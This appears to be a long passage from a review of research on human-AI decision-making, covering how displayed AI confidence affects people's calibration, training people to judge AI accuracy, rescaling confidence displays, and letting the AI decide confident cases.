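$$\text{log-odds}(\text{actual frequency}) = \alpha\,\text{log-odds}(x) + \beta$$

A perfectly calibrated person has an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the person's stated probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 (*over-extremity*). If $\beta$ is above 0, the person gives blasts too low a probability across the whole scale.

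Zhang and Maloney's equation has the same form, but it predicts how people perceive a probability they are given, whereas Hegeman and colleagues' equation predicts the truth from the probability a person states.

People in the conservative group had an average $\alpha$ of 0.291 at the start and 0.547 at the end. The next table shows what these values mean when $\beta$ is zero.

| Stated probability of a blast | Actual frequency at the start | Actual frequency at the end |
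|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 61% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% |

The conservative display removed a good part of the over-extremity, but a lot remained. In the recalibrated group, $\alpha$ stayed at about 0.28, and in the category group it rose only from 0.285 to 0.333. The values of $\beta$ were small from the start, and by the end none was clearly different from zero.

An $\alpha$ of 0.291 corresponds to multiplying one's log-odds by about 3.4, and an $\alpha$ of 0.547 to multiplying by about 1.8. Random error in people's answers also lowers $\alpha$, for the reason Erev, Wallsten and Budescu gave, so overconfidence may not account for all of the remaining gap.

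### Did people learn which cells are hard?

People could have reduced their over-extremity either by learning which cells are hard to classify and becoming less sure about those, or by becoming less sure about every cell, including the easy ones.

Accuracy depends only on whether an answer is above or below 50%, so it doesn't reflect differences in confidence on the same side of 50%. Resolution is more useful, but it reduces a set of probabilities to one number, so different sets can have the same resolution. Hegeman and colleagues give the example of two perfectly calibrated sources. Source A gives 0% for a sixth of the images, 100% for another sixth and 50% for the rest. Source B gives 21% for half of the images and 79% for the other half. Both have a resolution of about 0.083.

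Suppose a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease is above some threshold $t$. Treating a patient whose probability of disease is $q$ is worth $q - t$ on average, and not treating them is worth nothing.

| Doctor's threshold | Average value of source A | Average value of source B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.292 | 0.269 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.144 |

Sources A and B have the same resolution, but a doctor with a low threshold should prefer A, and one with a higher threshold should prefer B.

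The statistician David Blackwell set a stricter standard in 1951. One source is *Blackwell more informative* than another if everyone could decide at least as well with it, whatever their stakes. For calibrated probabilities about a yes-or-no question, this holds when the first source's probabilities are a *mean-preserving spread* of the second's, which means they have the same average but are more spread out around it. For example, a source that gives 20% for half of the images and 80% for the rest is more informative than one that always gives 50%. Neither source A nor source B is more informative than the other in this sense.

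To apply this standard, the researchers used the linear-in-log-odds model to replace each stated probability with the actual frequency it stood for. This cancels out any change a person makes to all their answers alike. Suppose someone used to say 90% for a group of images of which 65% were blasts, and now says 76% for similar images. Both answers are replaced with 65%, so the person's judgments are no more informative than before. If the person had learned that some of these images are harder than others, the 65% would have split into higher and lower values, making the judgments more informative.

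The judgments became only slightly more spread out, by about the same amount in all three groups. The category group never saw how sure the AI was about any cell, so the other groups don't seem to have learned much from seeing it. People in the conservative group apparently became less extreme across all cells, without learning which ones to doubt more.

This evidence is weaker than the calibration result. The researchers had preregistered their other analyses but not this one, and they compared the groups by looking at graphs, without a statistical test. They could have missed a small amount of learning about particular cells. But the accuracy and resolution results fit the same explanation, as does Friedemann and colleagues' finding that a partner's confidence didn't change people's AUC.

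As with calibration training, having less extreme confidence in all their answers could still help people decide when to follow an AI, though it wouldn't help them tell which of their own answers are weak. The experiment didn't test decisions about following an AI, since people worked alone at the end.

### Why a very accurate AI may be a bad example

To be calibrated, an AI that is right 94% of the time has to be about 94% sure on average, and a novice who is right 70% of the time should be about 70% sure. A novice who copies the AI's level of certainty will therefore be badly overconfident, even though the AI isn't. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) states more generally that forecasts that aren't accurate can't be both well calibrated and bold (widely spread out).

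A perfect AI's calibrated probabilities would all be 0% or 100%. Seeing them would be the same as seeing the right answers, which teaches people little about their own calibration.

The conservative display happened to suit these novices. Its reliability of 0.036 corresponds to a typical gap of about 19 percentage points between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. If an AI is right 94% of the time but understates its confidence by that much, its average displayed confidence is perhaps 75% to 80%, not far above the novices' own accuracy. The same display could make a skilled pathologist underconfident.

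The recalibrated display, however, didn't clearly make anyone worse. The $\alpha$ of the novices who saw it barely changed, even though the display gave near-certain probabilities for more than 80% of images and the novices for only about half. If people simply drifted towards the confidence they saw, this group should have become more extreme. So the experiment shows that a less certain AI can reduce over-extremity, but the evidence that a very certain one increases it still comes mainly from Li and colleagues' study, which had no comparison group.

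Seeing an AI's confidence may give people a better reason to lower their own than to raise it. If an AI that is right 94% of the time gives a cell only a 65% chance of being a blast, a novice can infer that the cell is hard to classify and that they shouldn't be 95% sure of their own answer. If the AI gives 99%, the novice learns that the cell is easy for the AI, but it may still be hard for them. Neither study tested this explanation.

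### What one image task can establish

Random assignment and preregistration make it fairly safe to conclude that the conservative display improved calibration in this task. Hegeman and colleagues also mention a similar earlier experiment in which the kind of display mattered, but participants in that experiment saw the AI's prediction and the right answer together.

It's less clear how far the result extends. All three displays came from one AI with one level of accuracy, and the experiment usually took less than an hour, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other subjects. The researchers also used only images of cells that three experts had classified unanimously, which left out the most doubtful ones. Experts who already know which cells are hard might learn nothing from a conservative display, or might come to doubt themselves too much.

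Chatbots may have different effects, since they can express uncertainty in words or about parts of an answer. In an exploratory analysis, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing a language model's uncertainty at different levels of detail changed the gap between people's confidence in themselves and in the model.

### Learning now or deciding now

The conservative display would be a poor guide for someone making a decision with the AI's help. Suppose the AI has a 94% chance of being right about a cell but the display shows 76%. Someone who is 80% sure of the opposite answer, and is right 80% of the time when that sure, would keep their answer. If their errors and the AI's are independent, the AI is right in about 80% of such disagreements, so the person would usually be wrong. The recalibrated display would have led them to follow the AI. To improve immediate decisions, some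 researchers have made an AI's displayed confidence more extreme than its accuracy justifies, whereas these novices learned better from a display that understated it.

A training program could avoid the conflict by using the conservative display only for practice and the calibrated one for real cases. But people who had practised with understated probabilities might assume the calibrated ones were understated too. Hegeman and colleagues argue that developers should always keep the calibrated probability available and tell learners when they alter it. They didn't test whether people would still learn to be less extreme from probabilities they knew to be too cautious.

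## Can people be trained to judge an AI's accuracy better?

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, so teaching them about the AI might help more than teaching them about themselves. One approach is to have people practice by seeing an AI's answers and then learning which were right. Another is to tell people what is wrong with the AI.

### Practice with an AI's confidence scores

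*Learning to Trust* tested practice on 200 people, who each completed 50 rounds in about nine minutes. In each round they watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out at once whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so nobody could check the AI by looking, and its confidence was the only useful clue. Because people had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's, the experiment isolates their judgment of the AI's accuracy. However, the dots were a cover story, and some people may have at first trusted their own impression of them.

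All four versions of the AI were right half the time. The table shows each version's typical confidence, calculated from the researchers' settings, and how people did in the first and last ten rounds.

| AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | People's correct judgments | Wrong answers people took as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% → 86% | 48% → 18% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% → 87% | 62% → 19% |
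| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% → 88% | Similar improvement |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% → 69% | 68% → 35% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. Correcting for miscalibration was only part of what they learned, because they first had to learn that the AI's confidence scores were worth using. Someone who trusted the standard AI whenever its confidence was above 50% would have been correct about 97% of the time from the first round, yet people in that group started at 62%. The 7-point gap between the overconfident and standard groups at the start, which practice removed, is a better measure of the harm from overconfidence.

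The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who had it were still correct no more than 60% of the time. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% did that badly.

### Baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence

The researchers modelled what people learned with the same kind of straight line on the log-odds scale that Zhang and Maloney used. If the AI states confidence $c$, the person's perceived AI accuracy $v$ is

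$$\text{log-odds}(v) = b + w \times \text{log-odds}(c)$$

*Baseline trust*, $b$, raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. *Sensitivity*, $w$, is how much perceived accuracy changes when the AI's confidence changes. A person who takes the AI's confidence at face value has a $b$ of 0 and a $w$ of 1. According to the model, people started with a $b$ of about 0.60 and a $w$ of about 0.69, so they expected the AI to be right 65% of the time when its confidence was 50%.

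After each round, the model compares $v$ with the result $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v) \times \text{log-odds}(c)$$

The learning rates, $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$, differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right. Suppose the overconfident AI tells a beginner that it is 80% confident. Under the model, the beginner expects it to be right 83% of the time. If the AI turns out to be wrong, the average learning rates for that group (0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$) lower $b$ from 0.60 to 0.22 and $w$ from 0.69 to 0.63. The next time the AI states 80% confidence, the beginner expects it to be right 75% of the time.

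Over the 50 rounds, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose to about 2.8 with all three AIs, including the standard one. These averages imply that people ended up trusting the overconfident AI when its confidence was above about 66%, and the underconfident AI when its confidence was above about 29%. The best cut-offs were about 73% and 27%, respectively.

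A sensitivity of 2.8 means that people treated the standard AI's 70% as if it were about 93%. They were right to adjust upward, and could have gone further, because the answers it rated at 70% were almost always right. So the "standard" AI wasn't calibrated in the usual sense. Its scores were too cautious, and people learned to correct for part of this.

With the reversed AI, people who learned the pattern ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a sign of error. The others ended at about zero, so on average they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned that it signaled error. By the model's estimates, the successful learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the others after the AI made an error. But the researchers sorted people by their results before comparing these rates, so the rates describe the difference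 between the groups more than they explain it.

Real confidence scores would be harder to learn from than the ones in this experiment, which separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The language models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so high confidence often went with wrong answers, and people would learn much less from a single result about how to read the next score.

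### Telling people that an AI is miscalibrated

If people can learn from experience to correct an AI's confidence, telling them that it needs correcting might be quicker. Two experiments, with 126 people each, tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. People said which city each photograph showed, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. They were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 70% of the time. In each experiment, the AI's confidence averaged 60% for a third of the people, 70% for another third, and 80% for the rest.

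In the first experiment, people practised on ten photographs without learning the answers and then judged 30 more. They found it hard to tell whether the AI was miscalibrated and tended to assume it wasn't. The overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong answers, and the underconfident one led them to pass up more right ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people beforehand whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed people the right answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. Most people now recognised what kind of AI they had, but those with a miscalibrated AI still gained less from it.

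| AI's average confidence | Wrong AI answers that people switched to | Right AI answers that people didn't switch to | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

The figures for correct AI answers look worse than they are. They fit the other results only if they include photographs on which the person had already given the AI's answer and so could not switch to it.

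With disclosure, people with the overconfident AI switched to fewer wrong answers than the corresponding group in the first experiment. However, the share of right answers that they didn't switch to was also higher, at 80% compared with 73%, or about 1.5 fewer switches to a right answer over the 30 photographs. Their gain in accuracy didn't clearly change. For people with the underconfident AI, disclosure made no clear difference to any of these measures, even though they had learned that the AI was more accurate than its stated confidence implied.

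People seem to have taken bad confidence scores as a sign of bad answers. People with a miscalibrated AI trusted its answers less than people with the well-calibrated one did, although all three AIs were equally accurate and people had seen their AI's accuracy during practice. In *Learning to Trust*, by contrast, people's baseline trust in the underconfident AI rose with practice.

The example that the researchers used to explain overconfidence may have made things worse. It described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would have estimated its accuracy at 60%, below their own. This exaggeration can't explain why people also distrusted the underconfident AI, because overstating that AI's underconfidence should have made them trust it too much.

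The comparison between practice and disclosure is imperfect. The second experiment included both, though ten results are far too few to reveal a 10-point gap, because an AI's score on ten photographs typically varies by about 14 points by chance. The researchers also recruited people for the two experiments separately, so the groups with and without disclosure may have differed in other ways. And people in the city experiments had their own answers to defend, unlike those judging the dots.

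### Telling people how much weight to give an AI

A University of Bath doctoral thesis, *Improving AI-Supported Decision-Making using Calibration Techniques* (2026), tested more specific advice than a warning that an AI is overconfident, which doesn't tell people what to do about it. The thesis defines "calibration" as using an algorithm's advice more when it is better than one's own judgment and less when it is worse. People can do this overall (*macro-level*) or from case to case (*micro-level*). This distinction is similar to the one Guo and colleagues make between reliance loss and discrimination loss.

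In two experiments, people had some ability to adjust from case to case, but three kinds of feedback improved neither their calibration nor their performance. The thesis then used simulations to compare rules for weighting advice. Most would have improved on what people did, and those closest to case-by-case adjustment worked best. When people received some of these rules as guidance, two of the rules improved case-by-case calibration, but neither improved performance.

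One possible reason is that moderate changes in how much weight people give an algorithm have little effect on accuracy. Suppose a person and an algorithm estimate a quantity with independent errors of the same typical size. Weighting the two estimates equally reduces the typical error by 29%. Giving the algorithm only 40% of the weight reduces it by 28%, and giving it 30% reduces it by 24%. Someone who moves from 30% to 40% is using the algorithm better, but their estimates could improve too little for an experiment to detect. Another possible reason is that real people may follow a rule only some of the time, while simulated people follow it exactly.

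### Teaching people where an AI fails

People can also learn which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that short descriptions of an AI's systematic failures made people more accurate. The researchers had expected people to overrule the AI on the cases described. People did so for one group of bird photographs, where most people without the description had missed the AI's mistakes, but not consistently elsewhere. They also relied on the AI more for cases that no description covered, perhaps because knowing where it failed made them more comfortable trusting it on the rest.

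In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search for these failures. They recorded how people did on a task with and without an AI, and an algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people had been wrong to follow the AI or wrong to ignore it. A language model described each group and refined the description by comparing cases inside and outside the group. New participants learned the resulting rules in a short course before they began the task. A rule might be to ignore the AI on pictures of highways at night.

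Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Everyone who got help from an AI first saw a card describing how accurate people and the AI were.

| Right answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
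| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no course | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic-light task, the course raised accuracy by 5.4 points. People chose the AI's answer for 25.5% of the photographs after the course, compared with 16.5% without it. They also took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

It's less certain that the rules themselves were responsible. Other participants took a reduced course that used a different algorithm to find the groups of cases, and they were right 80.4% of the time. This wasn't significantly better than having no course, so Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task can't explain the full course's success. But accuracy after the two courses differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance with about 50 people in each group.

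The course made no difference on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 explained its answers and often responded that it couldn't answer from the information given, so people may already have known when to doubt it. It was also 20 points more accurate than people alone, which left them fewer chances to improve on its answers.

Letting people work out the rules for themselves is less reliable. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants wrote down where they thought the AI did much better or worse than people. Only half were right, and they did better than the rest.

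### Training both judgments

Rules like these directly teach people where the AI is better than humans. But the rules are based on other people's results, so someone who is unusually good at spotting traffic lights at night would do worse by following a rule that suits the average person.

Another option is to train people's judgments of themselves and of the AI separately. Ma and colleagues, who trained only self-confidence, found that people sometimes made the wrong final choice even when their own confidence and the AI's both matched whether each was right. They suggested that people's perception of the AI's confidence might need correcting too, and proposed studying "dual calibration". No published experiment seems to have done this, or to have directly compared training people to judge themselves with training them to judge the AI.

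Such an experiment would matter because training only one judgment can make decisions worse. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time but feels 85% sure, and the AI is right 80% of the time but the person believes it is right 90% of the time. They overrate both, but they correctly follow the AI. If training corrects only their view of the AI, they believe it is right 80% of the time, still feel 85% sure of themselves, and start to overrule it. If they do so whenever they disagree, their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Correcting only their self-confidence would have done no harm here, because they would still have followed the AI.

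The ChatGPT users in Fernandes and colleagues' first study overrated ChatGPT and probably themselves too. Their estimate of how they would have scored without it was about two questions higher than unaided people's actual score.

A test of dual calibration would need four groups, trained to judge their own accuracy, the AI's, both, or neither. It would also have to equalise the time spent and the number of answers revealed across groups, or people who received both kinds of training might do better just because they had practised more.

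### What practice requires

People can learn from practice only if they find out whether the AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared chatbots that always argued for the right answer with chatbots that always argued for the wrong one. With feedback, people accepted the good chatbot's advice 67% of the time and the bad one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. The feedback also has to come soon. People who take an AI's advice about a diet or a career may wait years for the result, and even then they may not know whether the advice caused it.

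Even with prompt feedback, people were often persuaded by a bad chatbot when they were unsure of themselves. In the first of those experiments, 123 students talked with a chatbot about four questions on which they had felt very sure, and they learned the right answer after each one. When the bad chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. On a fifth question, where they had felt unsure, it persuaded them 61% of the time. Yet they rated this chatbot as often wrong and said they would be unlikely to follow its advice in real life.

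Those questions had only two possible answers, so a chatbot that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if people do the opposite of what it says. As with the reversed confidence scores, many people didn't learn to do this, though people who saw four errors in a row had weaker evidence to learn from than people who had 50 rounds of practice.

People also need to see enough errors. In *Learning to Trust*, participants saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, they would need about 1,250 rounds to see as many. A trainer could select cases so that half of the AI's answers are wrong, but this would teach people the wrong baseline trust. If the AI is right on 90% of real cases, a confidence score that went with right answers half the time in training would go with right answers 90% of the time in real use. People's baseline trust would be too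 low by 2.2 in log-odds. Their sensitivity could still be correct, as long as the AI's scores for right answers are distributed as they were in training, and so are its scores for wrong answers. The trainer would therefore also have to tell people the AI's real accuracy and hope that they adjust for it.

People may rarely change their estimates of an AI's accuracy even with plentiful feedback, as Biswas and colleagues found. But their participants reported their beliefs on a slider, while the people judging the dots showed theirs through choices that earned money. Such choices may reveal changes in belief that a slider doesn't.

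Feedback can also teach people to prefer the worse adviser. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a set of five studies with 1,351 people, participants repeatedly chose between lotteries with the help of advisers. They learned to prefer whichever adviser recommended the option that was better most of the time, even if that option was worse on average. Suppose one adviser's choices earn $1 more than another's nine times out of ten, but $20 less the tenth time. People who notice only which adviser does better more often will prefer the first and lose an average of $1.10 per choice. Practice could likewise teach people to trust an AI that is usually right but makes rare, very serious mistakes.

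Finally, what people learn is useful only while the AI stays the same. If a developer fixed the overconfident AI so that it behaved like the standard one, people who had learned to trust it only above about 66% confidence would reject roughly a fifth of its right answers. They could relearn the cut-off if they kept getting feedback, but *Learning to Trust* didn't test this, since none of its AIs changed. A change for the worse could do more damage, because people may stay confident, as they did when the assistant for video questions began giving wrong answers.

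## When does it help more to change the AI's output or the division of work?

Instead of training people, a developer can change what the AI displays or which decisions people make.

### Overstating the AI's confidence

If people respond too weakly to an AI's confidence, exaggerating the displayed confidence might compensate. For example, if an AI is 80% sure but people treat a displayed 80% as if it were 70%, displaying 90% might lead them to treat it as 80%.

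In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting incomes. People gave a first answer, saw the supposed AI's advice and confidence level, and could then revise their answer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

The researchers first recorded how 246 people used this advice, and found that they changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time. They fitted a statistical model to this behaviour and used it to choose the most helpful exaggeration. For whichever answer the advice favours, the formula is

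$$\text{log-odds}(\text{displayed}) = \alpha \times \text{log-odds}(\text{original}) + \beta$$

With a $\beta$ of 1, for example, the displayed confidence never falls below 73%. The best $\beta$ was large, so even low-confidence advice was displayed with fairly high confidence.

New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further test with British participants, it added 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The advice was right about 90% of the time on these two tasks and 78% on the other two, where exaggeration helped less. That makes sense, because exaggeration makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often.

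These participants never learned whether the advice was right on a particular question, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt over time, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. In *Learning to Trust*, people needed only 50 rounds with feedback to correct for an overconfident AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated what such learning would do in their fact-checking task. A designer who expected people to keep taking the numbers at face value would display 100% whenever the AI's probability that a statement was true was 75% or more, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. The designer would expect people to be right 74.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% when they see the AI's actual probabilities. Once people had learned what the displayed numbers meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly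 lower than if they had seen the actual probabilities. They could no longer tell a 75% probability from a 95% one, because both would be displayed as 100%. Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula displays different probabilities as different numbers, so people who learned to correct for it would lose the benefit but little information.

### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

Developers might also adjust a probability because people misperceive accurate ones. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used the weighting function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options:

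$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\bigl(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $w(p)$ is the weight people give to a probability $p$. With a $\gamma$ of 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for gains, people treat 90% as if it were 71%. To make them treat an event as 80% likely, a display would have to show about 95%. The researchers applied this inverse function to an AI's calibrated probabilities of rain and of loan outcomes.

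People's actions followed the AI's predictions more closely with the corrected probabilities than with ordinary calibrated ones. Calibration alone made little difference compared with the raw probabilities. People's stated trust in the AI was about the same in every version except a control in which the outcomes were random.

People can follow predictions more closely without deciding better, and decision accuracy was not one of the study's two main measures. The correction also spreads the displayed probabilities further apart, which by itself tends to raise a correlation, because larger differences stand out more against random variation in people's choices. People in the control group saw equally spread-out probabilities but followed them less, so they evidently noticed how the predictions turned out. Given enough time, they might also notice that "95%" events happen only 80% of the time.

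### How calibrated confidence can mislead

An AI's confidence can be calibrated across all cases and still mislead people because of how it relates to what they already know. Suppose someone sees 21 cards from a pile of 65 and has to guess the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. An AI gives them the chance of red, and it gives 60% for each of two equally common piles.

| | First pile | Second pile |
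|---|---|---|
| Red cards in the pile | 49 (75%) | 29 (45%) |
| AI's stated chance of red | 60% | 60% |
| Red cards the person sees, out of 21 | 11 | 15 |
| Best guess | Red | Black |

The AI is calibrated, since the two piles average 60% red. But the dealer misleadingly shows too few red cards from the first pile and too many from the second. A sensible person is more willing to guess red when they see more red cards, so if they guess red for the first pile, they will also guess red for the second and be right 60% of the time. The best guesses would be right 65% of the time.

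Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez had proved that this kind of conflict limits how well people can do if they put more trust in higher confidence. They measure it with the *maximum alignment error*:

$$\max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \Pr(\text{red} \mid a, h) - \Pr(\text{red} \mid a', h')$$

Here $a$ and $h$ are the AI's and the person's confidence in red. The error is the largest possible drop in the real chance of red when neither confidence falls. In the example it is 30 percentage points (75% − 45%). Someone who knew the dealer's trick could avoid the problem by treating extra red cards as a sign of black, but few people would work that out.

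Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people playing a 24-round version of this game. One group saw cards biased as in the example, which gave an alignment error of 0.20. A second group saw unbiased cards, with an error of 0.06, and a third saw cards biased the opposite way, with an error of 0.10. When people's first guess wasn't the best one, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

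However, these groups saw different cards, so they differed in more than alignment. A fourth group allows a better comparison because it saw cards with the same misleading bias as the first group. For this group, the researchers had recalibrated the AI's confidence separately for different levels of human confidence, using data from 302 other participants. In the example, the AI would ideally show 75% to a person who had seen 11 red cards and 45% to one who had seen 15. The actual adjustment was coarser and reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. People chose the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been the best one and weak when it hadn't.

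This method could help correct the radiologists' mistake of treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The display would show the chance of disease given both the AI's output and the radiologist's first impression, so the radiologist wouldn't have to work out how much the two overlap. But the radiologist would have to enter that impression first, and the system would need data from many past cases with known outcomes.

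### Trading accuracy for resolution

Rescaling an AI's confidence doesn't improve its resolution, which is how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. If a developer can improve resolution, people may benefit more than they would from a more accurate AI.

Suppose an AI is right 55% of the time and its confidence always shows whether it is right. A person who is right 57% of the time can take the AI's answer when it is right and use their own otherwise. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the person will be right on about 81% of questions (55% + 45% × 0.57). Now suppose the AI is right 66% of the time but its confidence doesn't show whether it is right. If the person is equally sure of every answer, they can do no better than always follow the AI and be right 66% of the time.

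The formula from Li and Steyvers covers the cases in between. For a calibrated person whose chance of being right is always $p$, and an AI with accuracy $a$, the best possible joint accuracy is

$$p\,\bigl[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + a\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{L(p)-L(a)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

The first term covers questions where the AI's confidence is too low and the person keeps their own answer. The second covers right answers that the person takes from the AI. $L$ stands for log-odds, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $d$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the AI's confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a $d$ of 1, and 0.99 to 3.3.

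They tested the idea on 110 people, who judged which of four colours had the most dots in 100 short animations. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs and learned the right answer every time. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Best possible by the formula |
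|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four that were right 66% of the time. People came close to the best possible results, and the group using the 55% AI slightly exceeded the formula's figure, perhaps because their own confidence varied and was informative. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each, but the less accurate AI's advantage over those three was statistically significant.

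Resolution matters less when people know very little about the task. Someone who is almost never right gains little from knowing when to rely on their own answer, so they should use the most accurate AI.

Developers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and resolution. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of open language models on a reading test and found that more accurate models usually had better resolution too, with a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC.

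### Estimating the person's accuracy for them

People who can't judge their own accuracy might be able to use a system's estimate of it. *Who Should I Trust* presents such a system for predicting incomes. Each person first judged 20 cases alone. The system inferred rules that would reproduce those answers, such as predicting a high income for people with many years of education, and the person could then edit the rules.

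For each new case, the system found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked whether the person's rules would get them right:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl[w_i\,r_i + 0.5\,(1-w_i)\bigr], \qquad w_i = \frac{2}{2+\text{distance}_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't. Less similar cases have a lower weight $w_i$ and count partly as coin flips. If the rules got eight of the ten right and every weight were 0.8, the estimate would be 74%.

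In a test with 30 people, the correlation between their average estimated accuracy and their actual accuracy was 0.48. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, the system picked the right one 76% of the time. A simpler rule, trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%, picked the right one 67% of the time.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. It compared three ways of using the estimates against having no AI and against an ordinary confidence display.

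| What people saw | Right final answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after giving their own if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| An explanation, with the AI's answer only if it was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Changing the order was clearly better than displaying the AI's confidence, while the evidence for the other two methods was weaker. People improved mostly by following the AI less when it was wrong.

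Changing the order or hiding the answer also doesn't require people to believe the estimates. Of the 59 people who saw both estimates, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, 15 said they ignored them, and 14 doubted that a system could judge their ability.

The task suited this method unusually well. People judged each case from five facts, so simple rules could approximate their judgments. People were also about as accurate as the AI, so choosing between the two could improve accuracy. Writing rules for how a radiologist reads a scan would be much harder.

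### Letting the AI decide some cases

If people overrule an AI too often when it is confident, a developer can let the AI decide those cases itself. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, these cases were the statements that the AI rated less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also used people's accuracy at each probability to predict the results of untried arrangements. They assumed that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, whatever rule produced it. They tested five arrangements in the second stage. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero seconds.

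| Who decides | What people see | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The share of all statements that are true | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three probabilities, for likely false, uncertain or likely true | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The share of the remaining statements that are true | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
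| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

All five results were within about 2 points of the predictions. The prediction was furthest off for people working without the AI's assessments. They did better than expected, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people.

Dividing the work between people and the AI raised accuracy by 2.6 points over letting people decide everything with the AI's help. The researchers estimated that perfectly correcting how people combined their evidence with the AI's would have added 2.2 points. In this task, dividing the work improved accuracy about as much as ideal training could have, and it required less than half the human work.

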